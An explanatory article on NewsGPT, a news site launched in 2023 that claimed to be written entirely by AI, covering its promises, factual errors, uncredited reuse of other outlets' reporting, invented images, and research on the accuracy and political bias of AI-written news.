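# NewsGPT: the 2023 news channel that claimed to be written entirely by AI

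## What was NewsGPT, and what did it promise?

NewsGPT is a news website that its chief executive, Alan Levy, launched on 1 March 2023 as "the world's first news channel to be generated entirely by artificial intelligence". It had no reporters. Its software wrote articles from what other people had published and illustrated them with AI-made pictures. Levy argued that removing journalists would also remove bias. The company later added video with computer-generated newsreaders, a personalised service and, in December 2023, a bulletin about football games that had not yet taken place.

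The company set out its promises in a press release, which Cape Business News published in full as *World's first AI-generated news channel launches* (2023). With "no reporters and no bias", NewsGPT would scan news websites, social media and government agencies around the world in real time and turn the material into stories that were "accurate, up-to-date, and unbiased". It would cover everything from politics and economics to science and technology, at any hour and free of charge. Levy promised viewers "the facts and the truth, without any hidden agendas or biases". The company wrote that, unlike other channels, its news was not influenced by advertisers, political affiliations or personal opinions. Bizcommunity, a South African business site, ran a slightly more careful version, in which the news only "aims to not be influenced" by them. It is unclear whether its editors or the company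 made the change.

The release claims that no reporters work on the site and that its stories are therefore accurate and unbiased. A company can make the first claim true simply by not employing reporters, but the second depends on how the software writes.

### How the software writes

In its launch description, the company mentioned only "machine learning algorithms" and "natural language processing technology", but the site's name and Levy's later statements suggest that it used a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text. To write an article, the model calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that might follow the text so far. The software picks one of the likelier options, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the article is complete. Because the training text includes a lot of journalism, the result usually reads like journalism.

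Nothing in that loop checks a sentence against the event it describes. When the most likely continuation is false, the model produces it in the same fluent tone as the rest. A false statement presented as fact in this way is called a hallucination. Bill Simpson-Young, chief executive of the Gradient Institute, an Australian AI research body, said in The New Daily's *Kuwaiti newsreader is just one facet of AI penetration of media* that language models are "designed to generate language" and that facts are a separate matter. A developer can lower the risk by feeding recent articles into the model and instructing it to rewrite them, which is roughly what NewsGPT promised when it said it would scan the world's news. But the model still predicts each figure in the rewritten article, so a figure can differ from the one in the source.

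Automated journalism, the production of news by software, is much older than NewsGPT and for most of its history worked differently. The systems of the 2010s placed facts such as company earnings or sports results into article templates (Mattis and de Vreese, 2025). A person wrote a sentence with gaps, such as "[company] made a profit of [amount], [up or down] from [amount] a year earlier", and the software filled each gap from a table. Early adopters valued the method for routine news built on clean, structured data, according to the encyclopedia entry *Automated Journalism* (Yeung and Dodds, 2024). The Associated Press and The New York Times have used automation for financial and sports coverage for over a decade.

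Errors in a template-written story are mundane and easy to trace. If the profit is wrong, either the table was wrong or somebody connected the wrong column, and an editor can find the mistake. But a template can only express what its author foresaw, so it suits box scores and is useless for a coup. An LLM can produce a passable article about a coup, a murder trial or a heatwave, but it doesn't take its facts from a table that an editor can check. Its raw material is mostly prose that other people have already reported and written. NewsGPT had no reporters of its own, so it still depended on other people's reporting.

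### Who ran it

The fullest outside description of the early site is *NewsGPT publishes an array of AI-generated falsehood*, by Annie Lab, a fact-checking project at the University of Hong Kong. Annie Lab found that in May 2023 NewsGPT posted an average of only five stories a day, though it claimed to scan the world in real time. The stories covered international affairs, business and sport, and carried the byline "AI Bot V27".

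NewsGPT's ownership is unclear. The site's terms and conditions linked it to Maximum Output Trading 103 CC, a South African company, but Annie Lab could find nothing more about the company online. Levy did not respond to Annie Lab's request for an interview. The contact details in *World's First AI-Generated News Channel Launches*, a wire copy of the launch release, place NewsGPT in Las Vegas and misspell its name as "NewGPT". Both locations are consistent with Levy's account of his path as an entrepreneur from South Africa to the United States, which he gave in a podcast interview, COVER's *AI in Journalism*. *Journalism without journalists* (Fieiras Ceide, Fernández Lombao and Túñez López, 2025), a study of news outlets run almost entirely by software, includes an interview with another NewsGPT executive, chief technology officer Deon Schwabsky.

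The company did not disclose which models it used. When Harrison Dupré asked at the launch for *Guy Launches News Site That's Completely Generated by AI*, an article for the technology site Futurism, a spokesperson answered that NewsGPT ran on a "combination of AI programs" and added that AI had written part of the email. Harrison Dupré thought this was an odd thing to withhold for a company that accused other newsrooms of hidden agendas. Levy's undated promotional article, *Seven reasons to get your news from AI*, later credited the service to "proprietary Large Language Models" but named none. The phrase could mean models the company had built itself or closed commercial models it was renting. Without the models' names, readers could not look up who made them, what is public about their training or where they tend to go wrong.

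The company was more forthcoming about human oversight, meaning checks by a person who could correct or withdraw a story. It told Harrison Dupré that "there are no human fact-checkers" and accepted that hallucinations "might happen". The terms and conditions went further, stating, according to Annie Lab, that the service did not independently review or verify its content and did not guarantee accuracy. So within months of the launch, readers could find both Levy's press release promising the truth and the company's disclaimer. Such disclaimers are common on websites, but this one fit poorly with a service whose whole selling point was reliability.

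Even so, the promises about checking grew. At the launch, the company told Harrison Dupré that it was still developing a "best practice system" for sources and links. EngineerIT's *AI News is here! CNN should be scared!*, an undated promotional text from a South African trade site, says that every article already includes attribution (telling readers where a fact or quotation came from) and fact-checking links. CIO SA, a magazine for technology executives, repeated that claim in a news round-up in about June 2023, around the time Annie Lab was finding stories with no attribution. A later promotional article, EngineerIT's *Could AI end biased journalism?*, says that language models cross-check each story against several credible sources before publication. It doesn't explain how the check works or what happens to a story that fails it.

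### How far was it a first?

The company repeatedly used the word "first", both at the launch and for later products. If this is read broadly as a claim to be the first to publish news written by software, it is wrong by many years. The Associated Press and The New York Times had already done so, as had Radar, a British service that was producing 30,000 automated stories a month by 2019, a figure Fieiras Ceide and colleagues cite. Even a publication without human writers had a narrow precedent in StatSheet, a site covering American college basketball that ran entirely on an automated program in the 2010s.

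News outlets had already published text written by language models before March 2023. The Guardian printed an essay by OpenAI's GPT-3 in September 2020, though its editors chose and spliced the passages. In January 2023, Futurism revealed that the technology site CNET had used an AI tool to write at least 77 stories.

The other precedent cited is the AI newsreader. *Indian and Southeast Asian broadcasters embrace AI news presenters* recounts that in 2018 the Chinese state news agency Xinhua and the search company Sogou introduced synthetic presenters, using video footage for their faces and machine learning for their voices and movements. Like NewsGPT, Xinhua's newsreader was billed as a world first, and that claim was also open to challenge, since informitv traces the virtual newscaster back to Ananova, a character that Britain's Press Association developed in 2000. These cases are less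 relevant to NewsGPT than they seem, because a synthetic newsreader presents a script but need not write it. The computer scientist Peter Vamplew made this distinction to The New Daily when a Kuwaiti outlet unveiled its own presenter, saying he would have been more worried if the system had been generating the news. In its first months, NewsGPT used software to write the text and had no presenter to read it.

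The narrower claim that NewsGPT was the first general news outlet to hand all its writing to AI may still be true, but the evidence supports little more than calling it an early example. Fieiras Ceide and colleagues searched academic repositories and the web for complete outlets under almost exclusively algorithmic management, and found two in the world, NewsGPT and a radio station called Intar Radio. This gives the claim some support, but the result depends on what counts as a complete outlet, and such a search will miss obscure sites that do not advertise their methods. A Spanish case study, *El impacto de la IA en el ejercicio periodístico* (2025), also describes NewsGPT as "considered" the first such channel, though this mostly shows how widely the press release spread. France 24's *World's first news network powered by generative AI to launch in March* (2024) called a rival, Channel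 1, the first, ten months after Levy had claimed that title for NewsGPT.

### From text site to news forecast

In March 2023 NewsGPT was a website of written stories and AI-made images. Towards the end of that year the company added what it called the first round-the-clock AI-generated news channel, with computer-generated presenters delivering the bulletins. The date is approximate because the best evidence for it is a release of 7 December 2023, in which NewsGPT (2023) mentioned in passing that the channel had recently launched. By April 2024 COVER's *AI in Journalism* (2024) was introducing Levy as the founder of the "first live 24/7 AI news station".

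It is hard to establish how well NewsGPT worked as television. More than two years later, a continuous AI broadcast was still a stunt for a much better documented company. *I Went On An AI Show* (Konrad, 2026) reports that the video start-up Mirage, which had raised $75 million that March, regarded a single 24-hour simulated news channel as its biggest experiment to date.

In its December release, the company announced a "news forecast". The first edition, due to air on Friday 8 December, would report the results of American football games to be played that Sunday. The company said the method combined deep learning and applied mathematics, and attributed it to a team that included "MIT mathematicians and Cambridge machine learning experts", none of whom it named. It planned to forecast market movements, Oscar winners and elections later, and said the model would improve by learning from each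 round of predictions. Levy said that "the results are less important than the methodology, our present focus isn't accuracy", though the eventual aim was "a fairly accurate news forecast".

Presenting a football prediction as a report of a result is a problem because a report tells the audience that something has happened. There is nothing wrong with the predicting itself, which bookmakers do and statistical models do quite well. Nine months before the December release, the same chief executive had been offering facts and truth, and the release still closed with the company's commitment to "fact-based news" under the slogan "The Inhuman Truth".

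The company compared itself to the early weather forecasters, whom sceptics had also mocked. Its release dates the debut of weather forecasting to 1961, but the Times of London was printing daily forecasts in 1861. The comparison would be fair if NewsGPT had recorded how accurate its predictions were, as weather forecasters do. It did link to a list of its predictions, so anyone could have checked them on the Sunday night. But Roberts (2024), in *From the editor's desk*, a review for a South African instrumentation magazine, found little information on how the reports had matched the actual results.

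Levy described Project CYON as a way for readers to assemble a "news playlist", with plenty of technology and no sport if they liked, and invited them to sign up for a beta test. The article is undated, but it mentions avatars and virtual sets, which suggests that it dates from the time of the video channel or later. Personalisation is hard to reconcile with the founding promise, because a service that selects stories to suit each reader no longer gives everyone the same account of the day. The company came close to conceding this in its own publicity. In EngineerIT's later article, the case for NewsGPT opens with a warning that personalised feeds create echo chambers, and ends by recommending the site as an alternative to "personalised bias".

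When Roberts tried the site for the October 2024 review, NewsGPT was still in beta, nineteen months after its launch. It had the avatars, which Roberts found "a little bit creepy". A search for South African news brought up little, and the forecasting section was blank.

The site was still publishing after that review. *Comparative studies of AI-Generated and Human-Written News* (Zhang, 2025), a University of Padua thesis, compares NewsGPT's articles with The Guardian's, using more than 100,000 that the two published between February and September 2025. Fieiras Ceide and colleagues also treated NewsGPT as a working outlet in the study they submitted in June 2025. There is no reliable public evidence of whether it is still publishing in 2026.

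Two unrelated products share the name. Cyber Daily's *MEAA, News Corp staff concerned with company's new AI news generator* (2025) reports that News Corp Australia was developing an in-house tool in 2025 to write articles in the style of its own journalists, which alarmed their union. E2E Networks' *A Deep Dive Into the Architecture of an AI-Powered News Summarization App* (2024) describes the other, an open-source news summariser by the developer Tim K.C. Ho, also known as Neotice.

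## Were its stories accurate, and where did they come from?

Outsiders who checked NewsGPT's stories found wrong figures, invented pictures and articles that closely followed uncredited reports by CNN, Reuters and CBS News. Nobody has measured how common these faults were. In the most thorough check, Annie Lab's June 2023 analysis, fact-checkers sampled dozens of articles and images and described individual cases, but gave no error rate.

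### The Chinese economy

On 7 May 2023 NewsGPT published an article headlined "China's economy slows in Q1". It put growth in the first quarter of 2023 at 4.8%, down from 4.9% in the previous quarter, and called this the slowest pace in a year. The article did not name an indicator, but news reports on economic growth usually mean growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Annie Lab compared these figures with those from China's National Bureau of Statistics, which the state news agency Xinhua had reported on 18 April.

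| | NewsGPT | Official GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| First quarter of 2023 | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Change | down 0.1 points | up 1.6 points |

The figure for China's first-quarter growth was only 0.3 percentage points too high, but the figure for the previous quarter was 2 points too high, which made an acceleration look like a slowdown. First-quarter growth was actually the fastest since the first quarter of 2022, so the headline was wrong to report a slowdown.

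The article cited no source, so nobody outside the company can be sure where the 4.8% came from. Annie Lab suggests that it may have been the growth of China's foreign trade over the same period. China's GDP also grew 4.8% in the first quarter of 2022, so the software may have picked up a year-old figure. Neither explanation accounts for the 4.9%.

An editor also couldn't have spotted the mistake just by reading the article, because a growth rate of 4.8 is lower than one of 4.9 and the headline correctly describes that as a slowdown. Catching the mistake required looking up the official figure, and NewsGPT employed nobody to do that.

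### Other newsrooms' reporting

Annie Lab found that NewsGPT's stories came mainly from international news organisations such as CNN and Reuters, without attribution, although NewsGPT claimed to scan many sources.

The fact-checkers' most detailed example is a NewsGPT article about a heatwave in Southeast Asia, which they compared with CNN's. Both articles gave identical temperature records for five places, in the same order: Tuong Duong in Vietnam, Luang Prabang and Vientiane in Laos, and Bangkok and Tak in Thailand. Both had the same quotation from Prayuth Chan-ocha, then Thailand's prime minister, and an identical sentence saying that April and May are the region's hottest months. Both cited a 2022 study that predicted more frequent dangerous heatwaves. CNN identified the study, but NewsGPT left out its title, its authors and their university. NewsGPT also used a shortened version of CNN's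 quotation from the study's lead author, Lucas Vargas Zeppetello, without mentioning him.

Some of these matches would mean little on their own. Two outlets covering the same heatwave will report the same records, and any accurate quotation of the prime minister will have the same words. The matching order of the places is less likely to be a coincidence, since five places can be listed in 120 ways, or 24 if they are grouped by country. CNN's article was probably the source, given this order, the identical sentence and the scientist's remark. Annie Lab found two more NewsGPT stories that closely resembled CNN's.

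In other cases NewsGPT used reporting that a single newsroom had obtained. On 6 June it reported that Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, was worth around $5 billion, based on private share trades. This was a Reuters exclusive, for which Reuters had spoken to people with knowledge of the matter and received an email with the details. NewsGPT mentioned neither Reuters nor its sources. On 8 May it published an article on the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger that read like an interview, although the company said publicly that it did no original reporting. CBS News had just interviewed Kissinger on camera, and NewsGPT's article included the hypothetical questions about Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin that the CBS journalist Ted Koppel had asked.

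Leaving out the source makes errors harder to find. Readers who know a story came from Reuters can open the original, compare the figures and see whether Reuters has since corrected them. They can also judge how far to trust the story. NewsGPT's readers had no way of knowing that this valuation rested on unnamed people and an email, which is a reason for some caution.

Paraphrasing without credit also deprives reporters of the benefit of their work. Reuters had to find people who knew about the trades and persuade them to talk, whereas software can rewrite the result in seconds. If readers get the story without hearing of Reuters, the agency gains no audience or reputation from it. Harrison Dupré had raised this at the launch, asking whether paraphrasing journalists without credit was just plagiarism of the same people Levy accused of having hidden agendas. At that point, the articles occasionally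 gave the source of a figure but hardly ever linked to anything.

### Plagiarism and copyright

Plagiarism is presenting somebody else's work as your own, which is a breach of professional ethics. The work can be reporting or ideas as well as wording, and crediting the source clearly is usually enough to avoid plagiarism. Copyright is a legal right to control the copying of a particular piece of expression. It does not protect facts, and crediting the author does not excuse an infringement.

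NewsGPT's Neuralink story therefore looks like plagiarism but would probably make a weak copyright case, because a company's valuation is a fact that anyone may repeat. The heatwave article would make a somewhat stronger case, since it shared some of CNN's wording and selection of material, but one plain sentence about the weather is weak grounds for a lawsuit. American law also allows a narrow claim against competitors who take "hot news". The claim dates from a 1918 Supreme Court case that the Associated Press won against a rival agency, and courts now rarely apply it. Annie Lab wrote only of "possible plagiarism" and made no legal accusation.

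CBC/Radio-Canada and other Canadian media organisations are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over copyright, according to the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by European and North American public broadcasters.

NewsGPT defended its stories as "new and original". The company told Harrison Dupré that it also used its AI model to check for text that matched existing content too closely and to try to correct it. This is a better answer to a copyright complaint than to a charge of plagiarism. Rewording a sentence that is too close to CNN's lowers the legal risk, but CNN's reporters still gathered the facts and get no credit. The rewording also makes the borrowing harder to detect. The screening did not always work, as the identical sentence in the heatwave article shows.

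### Invented pictures

Annie Lab found many AI-made images of criminal suspects that looked nothing like the real people. It showed three of them beside real photographs. The three images were supposed to show a former US Marine charged over a death on the New York subway, a man arrested for killing a delivery driver, and a man charged with murdering four students in Idaho. NewsGPT ran the pictures with the suspects' real names and did not warn that the faces might be inaccurate.

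This may be the most harmful thing that Annie Lab found. An image generator that has not learned what a particular person looks like will still produce a convincing face. When a site prints that face next to a name and a murder charge, readers will assume it shows the accused, and it could resemble somebody who has nothing to do with the case.

NewsGPT did credit its source in an article about a Chinese military base, saying that CNN had published exclusive satellite images from the company BlackSky on 1 May. But it illustrated the article with an AI-made aerial view that looked nothing like the real images. Readers would naturally have assumed it was one of them.

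### What the company said about checking

The company had admitted in its terms and conditions and in emails to Harrison Dupré that nobody checked the stories, despite Levy's talk of "the facts and the truth". It attributed the missing links to NewsGPT and AI being "in hyper-growth phases" and said it was committed to learning fast. About three months later, Annie Lab was still finding stories without sources.

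The terms effectively left readers to check the stories, but NewsGPT gave them no sources to check against. Leaving the checking to readers might be defensible for a service that links to its sources.

EngineerIT's later promotional article describes cross-checking against several sources that also covers "geo-locations and meta-images", though it is unclear what that involves. The article is undated and may describe software that the company built after 2023, so the earlier errors don't disprove it. A check of this kind should have caught the Chinese growth figures, which were easy to find. It would have been less useful for the Neuralink story, because other outlets carrying the valuation would mostly have been repeating Reuters.

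### A second look in January 2024

*A Descriptive Analysis for the Future of Journalism Studies* (Katamba and Kayıhan, 2024) is the only academic case study that looks closely at individual NewsGPT stories from this period. In what they call a descriptive analysis, Katamba and Kayıhan, from a university in Ankara, looked at how the site sorted its news, compared some of its stories with other outlets' reports and put questions to the company. They discuss nine articles and one video bulletin, most from January 2024, and do not explain how they chose them. Like Annie Lab's, their study can show that a problem existed but not how often it occurred.

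Their best example is a story about the earthquake that struck Turkey and Syria on 6 February 2023. NewsGPT published it on 22 November, more than nine months later, as if the earthquake had just happened. The site reported that the death toll was "rising steadily" and that hospitals were struggling to cope with the injured, but didn't say when the earthquake had occurred. Most of this would have been accurate in February, so the error differs from the one about China. The software had apparently reproduced old news correctly but presented it as current, on a site that promised to report in real time.

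NewsGPT's pictures had not improved. For a story about Jared Armstrong, a Jewish basketball player, it used a drawing of an unidentified man with a hat, a beard and a Star of David. When somebody sprayed a swastika at a Holocaust memorial in Philadelphia, NBC News showed a person making a simple drawing on a wall. NewsGPT's image greatly exaggerated the damage, showing a monument covered in colourful paint with flowers scattered around it.

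Katamba and Kayıhan also object to what the site left out. On 23 January 2024 it ran two stories about the deaths of 21 Israeli soldiers in Gaza. The researchers found no coverage of Palestinian casualties, although the Turkish broadcaster TRT reported at least 50 people killed and 120 injured around Khan Younis within 24 hours. The site had a category for the war between Russia and Ukraine but none for the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. These are fair criticisms of the site's balance, but they do not show that anything in the two stories was false.

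The study is weaker on numbers. It criticises a NewsGPT headline about inflation declining to 3.4% in 2023, because US inflation had risen to 3.4%. Both are true, since the annual rate rose from 3.1% in November to 3.4% in December 2023 but was down from 6.5% in December 2022. The researchers also check the figures in the article on China's growth, which are for the first quarter of 2023, against the official rate for the fourth quarter, 5.2%. That comparison cannot show whether the figures were wrong, though Annie Lab had already shown that they were.

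The researchers opened that article on 4 January 2024 and quote the same 4.8% and 4.9%, so the wrong figures were still online about half a year after Annie Lab had published the right ones. The company's answers to the researchers help explain why. Under each story was a box titled "Teach our AI", where readers could click "share the truth" or "fake news". When the researchers asked what happened to stories that readers reported as fake, the company replied that "the articles are not deleted" and that it used the information for future articles. A newspaper is expected to correct an article when it learns of an error in it, but NewsGPT instead collected votes that recorded only whether readers believed the story.

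Katamba and Kayıhan conclude that the site's news is "both biased and disinformative". "Disinformative" usually implies an intention to deceive, and they offer no evidence of one, so "misleading" better describes their examples.

### How well AI reports news now

These findings concern software from 2023 and early 2024, which is now very old. The best recent evidence comes from tests of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Like NewsGPT, these assistants summarise what journalists have reported, but they answer users' questions, whereas NewsGPT picked its own subjects and published finished articles. The error rates below therefore cannot be applied to automated news sites.

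The BBC ran the first of these tests. It gave four assistants access to its website and had its journalists review their answers to questions about the news. Owen (2025) reported for Nieman Lab that 51% of the answers had significant problems and 19% introduced factual errors. About quotations, the report said that 13% of those attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article cited.

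The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then joined the BBC for the larger study, published in October 2025. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems, at 20%.

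Gemini raised the headline figure considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three assistants. Most of Gemini's problems were with sourcing, and the test may have contributed to them. The journalists began each question by asking the assistant to use their organisation's material where possible, and Gemini often named the broadcaster without linking to anything it had published.

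Many of the errors resemble NewsGPT's. Some assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death. Nearly half the answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The American broadcaster NPR complained that Perplexity had mixed direct quotations with paraphrase without using quotation marks, which NPR said could be considered plagiarism.

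The assistants seem to have improved between the two studies. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The comparison is rough because the samples were small and the first round used paid versions of some assistants.

The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not seem to have published a follow-up. In July 2026 the trade site Advanced Television still cited the October 2025 results in its coverage of an EBU event, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The article also cited a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, up from 7% the year before.

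Another test from 2026 is more encouraging, though it measured something different. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes an experiment by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in only 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. Ordinary search results failed in 15% of cases. Sourcing was still a weakness. Meta's assistant attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, but the claim came from a video impersonating the magazine.

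For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods on the more sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, including on questions that affected people's rights and entitlements.

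## Can news written without journalists be unbiased?

Much of the early coverage repeated NewsGPT's claim to be unbiased without questioning it. The Indian news agency IANS published a short story that ran in Dubai's Gulf News and, as *World's first AI-generated news channel called NewsGPT launched*, in Chennai's DT Next. Nearly all of it came from the company's press release, and in places IANS stated the company's claims as fact, including that the software wrote "accurate, up-to-date, and unbiased" stories. IANS added that the channel was apparently threatening media jobs, and it wrongly described OpenAI, the maker of the new GPT-4 model, as owned by Microsoft, which was only an investor. Analytics Drift's *NewsGPT, world's first AI-generated news channel* called the launch "historic".

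The technology site Interesting Engineering was more guarded. It opened its March 2023 article, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, by describing NewsGPT as "purportedly" the world's first and saying that the outlet "claims" to provide balanced reporting.

Futurism's Harrison Dupré called the site "an absolutely horrible idea" and asked readers not to get their news from it. Harrison Dupré argued that people design and build language models, and that the models reflect humanity, often its worst parts, so a newsroom without reporters still has human bias in its software. The argument was about the technology in general, and Harrison Dupré did not test NewsGPT's stories for slant.

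### Levy's argument

In his promotional article, Levy traced bias to the personal views of journalists and the political interests of owners. The argument is better than its slogan, because reporters vote, have friends and want careers, and owners may want a tax cut or a friendly minister, while a language model doesn't vote or own shares. It can also run all night for less than one correspondent would cost, and read far more outlets than any editor. Levy added that it could filter out noise and give each reader the subjects they care about.

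Much of this is true, but it is an argument about motives, and a text can favour one side even if nobody who produced it meant it to. The argument about owners also applies to NewsGPT. Its owner chose the models, sources and instructions, and would not name the models to Harrison Dupré.

### Where slant gets in

Software that rewrites the news depends on its sources. Annie Lab found that NewsGPT drew mainly on outlets such as CNN and Reuters. Editors there had already decided which events to cover, whom to call and what to leave out. NewsGPT's version of the CBS News interview with Henry Kissinger even kept some of Ted Koppel's questions. It was inconsistent for Levy to accuse established newsrooms of hidden agendas while treating their output as raw fact.

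Using more sources would dilute the habits of any one newsroom, but a person or program still has to choose them. AI chatbots now do this for each question, with uneven results. NewsGuard, which sells reliability labels for news sources and so has an interest in the problem, tested seven chatbots on American election questions in 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The choice of sources also varies with the model. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for and cited when asked about that year's Senate races, and found that Grok drew heavily on The New York Times and Claude on Wikipedia.

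The choice of stories matters at least as much as their wording. In May 2023 NewsGPT published about five stories a day, so it left out most of the world's news. Careful wording can't make up for such omissions, and Katamba and Kayıhan complained that stories were missing from the site's coverage of Gaza.

The best evidence on NewsGPT's wording is the October 2024 review by Roberts. Roberts found "tragically" and "heartbreaking discovery" in a report on a drone attack in Ukraine, and thought that the phrases looked contrived and that normal news doesn't carry that kind of emotion. The words express a judgement, which the site had promised to leave out, though plenty of newspapers write like this and calling a deadly attack tragic is hardly partisan. The software may have copied the words from a source or added them because reports of attacks often contain them.

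Roberts found the writing otherwise bland and the pictures poor, including one that showed President Biden with three fingers. A report on green ammonia, which is made with renewable energy, was much better. It put most of the available information in a logical order, and Roberts thought the site could be useful for readers who wanted the reports on a big event in one place. That is a fair point in NewsGPT's favour, since language models are good at compiling what others have published. Few readers, however, have a political stake in how a report describes green ammonia.

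Tailoring news to each reader, which Levy counted as an advantage, can add its own slant. Leaving out sport for a reader who dislikes it does little harm. But as EngineerIT acknowledged in its promotion of NewsGPT, the algorithm may offer more politically biased stories to a reader who often clicks on them. That reader would get a lopsided picture even if every story in the feed were fair.

### What the studies measured

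A model's training is the hardest of these influences to see from outside. The model learns from human writing which words usually go with which subjects, and its developers then train it further to adjust its tone and caution. Researchers therefore measure the effects of training by comparing a model's inputs with its outputs.

The largest such comparison is by Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. They had three browsers, Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet, each summarise the same 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. A language model, GPT-5.2, then rated each article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right. Its ratings matched human ones 80% of the time in a check on 25 articles and their 75 summaries.

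The results partly support Levy. Summaries were more neutral than the original for 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones. Summaries of neutral articles stayed neutral 94.7% of the time. The summaries toned down anger in more than half of the articles that expressed it. They were also mostly faithful, with 82.8% of sentences supported by the original article and only 2.5% contradicting it.

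But about seven in ten slanted articles came out no more neutral than they went in. A site that feeds partisan reporting through a model should expect to publish most of the slant. The softening was also uneven between the parties:

| Stance of the original article | Share given a more neutral summary |
|---|---|
| For Democrats | 34.9% |
| Against Democrats | 33.3% |
| For Republicans | 41.2% |
| Against Republicans | 22.6% |

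The browsers toned down praise of Republicans almost twice as often as criticism of them. The gap was widest in Edge, which toned down praise 53% of the time and criticism 24% of the time. Xia and colleagues suggest that this may reflect differences in how the original articles expressed their views, rather than a preference in the software, though the effect on readers is much the same. Because each test began with an article that a person had written and the researchers had picked, the study cannot show what happens when software chooses the stories.

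*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested 13 openly available models on a task closer to what NewsGPT promised. Each model had to combine several articles about the same event, from left, centre and right, into one summary. The models gave too little room to the centrist articles and too much to the partisan ones. The largest models were often less fair than the mid-sized ones. Instructions to be fair helped some models and not others, and no method tested reliably preserved the sources' attitudes towards the people and organisations in the story.

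Huang and colleagues used five measures because there is no single definition of a fair summary. Suppose a summary draws on five articles about a tax bill, four from left-leaning outlets and one from a right-leaning outlet. On one measure, the summary scores well if it gives the two sides equal space, and on another if it keeps the four-to-one proportion of the sources. Both are reasonable ideas of fairness, but a summary that does well on one will do badly on the other. So a company that promises unbiased news has to pick a definition, which is an editorial decision even if an engineer makes it.

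In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to summarise 1,000 articles, sometimes faithfully and sometimes with a left, right or centre slant, and used Gemini 3 Pro to label the results. When a summary missed its target, the label was usually "centre". This is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' finding that models neglect the centre, but the two teams used mostly different models and different judges, and only Huang and colleagues asked for several articles to be merged. Language models do not seem to share one bias that a publisher could measure once and correct for.

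The instructed summaries do more to weaken Levy's case. When told to lean left, Grok 4 wrote summaries that Gemini labelled left-leaning 95% of the time. When told to lean right, it wrote summaries that Gemini labelled right-leaning 83% of the time. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 85% and 61%. These results depend on the judgement of Gemini, which was one of the nine models. Even so, an owner with an agenda can apparently get slanted copy from some models with a short instruction, whereas a reporter given the same instruction can refuse, resign or tell a rival newspaper.

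Models are also poor judges of whether they have removed bias. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz, 2026) reports two experiments in which a model rewrote liberal headlines to make conservatives trust them more. In the first, six models simulating conservative readers predicted a solid effect, but real readers showed none. Rewriting helped when it changed the ideological framing and not just the wording, but the models still misjudged which readers it would work on. NewsGPT had no person to notice such mistakes.

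### What reporters do besides hold opinions

Levy treated reporters mainly as a source of bias, but they also produce the material that everybody else rewrites. They go to floods and courtrooms, ask for documents, and call people who would rather not talk. Roberts argued that the software will never get a scoop because it can't go out and ask questions. Without Reuters, NewsGPT would have had no Neuralink story. If every outlet worked as NewsGPT did, there would soon be nothing to rewrite except official statements and social media posts, which are seldom neutral.

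Software can imitate the form of an interview. For Mirage's simulated news channel in 2026, an AI newsreader questioned an avatar of Konrad, a journalist, built from interviews he had given before. A real interviewer can catch somebody off guard or notice that they have avoided the question, which seems unlikely to happen between two avatars.

Reporters and editors can also be held responsible for what they publish. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of about 200 works on AI and journalism, divides editorial authority into the right to decide what gets published, the standing to have one's claims accepted as knowledge, and responsibility for the outcome. A newspaper normally holds all three, but NewsGPT separated them. Its software chose what to publish, CNN and Reuters had the standing, and readers had nobody to hold responsible for stories bylined "AI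 Bot V27".

Readers who know a columnist or a newspaper can take their politics into account, and can complain when they go too far. Xia and colleagues mention an argument that framing and tone help reveal journalists' perspectives. A smooth, unsigned summary removes those clues but may keep the slant.

Employing a journalist is not enough to solve this. Nota, which ran 11 AI-assisted local news sites from California to Georgia, had a reporter in Guatemala overseeing its two sites for Henrico and Chesterfield counties in Virginia. After Axios reported plagiarism on those sites in March 2026, Nota fired the reporter and closed the whole network within two days (Axios, *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found*, 2026). Lappas, a local publisher whose work the sites had copied, said nobody from the company had apologised or explained what went wrong.

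### Channel 1

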